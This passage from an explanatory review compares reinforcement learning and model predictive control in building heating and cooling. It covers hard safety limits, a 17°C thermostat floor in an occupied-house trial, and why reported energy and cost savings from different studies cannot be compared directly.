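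The software guaranteed limits on these actions directly, so those limits were hard. To keep future sensor readings within limits, it relied on a prediction model with a pessimistic margin, so the limits on the building's state held only if the predictions were accurate enough. If no action passed these checks, the old controller took over. According to the survey, the tests are evidence that reinforcement learning can work in commercial cooling, but two experiments are not a broad, lasting rollout.

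*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a test in an occupied house. A fixed rule prevented both the learned policy and the conventional predictive controller from setting the thermostat below 17°C. The policy began by imitating the house's previous controller, so the residents were not exposed to random exploration. The paper credits the rule with preventing unsafe indoor temperatures, but the rule limits only the thermostat setting. The house could still fall below 17°C if the heating broke down or was too weak for a very cold night.

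Results from different buildings are hard to compare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and cooling, cites a predictive controller that saved about 12% of energy and changed comfort by less than 0.5°C. It also cites a deep Q-learning controller that cut energy costs by up to 45% and kept temperatures within 1.2°C of their targets. These figures don't show which controller was better, because the larger saving is in cost rather than energy and came with a looser tolerance. The review lists the lack of hard guarantees as an obstacle to model-free control of buildings, because model-free controllers usually rely on penalties and on ending a training run early when something goes wrong.
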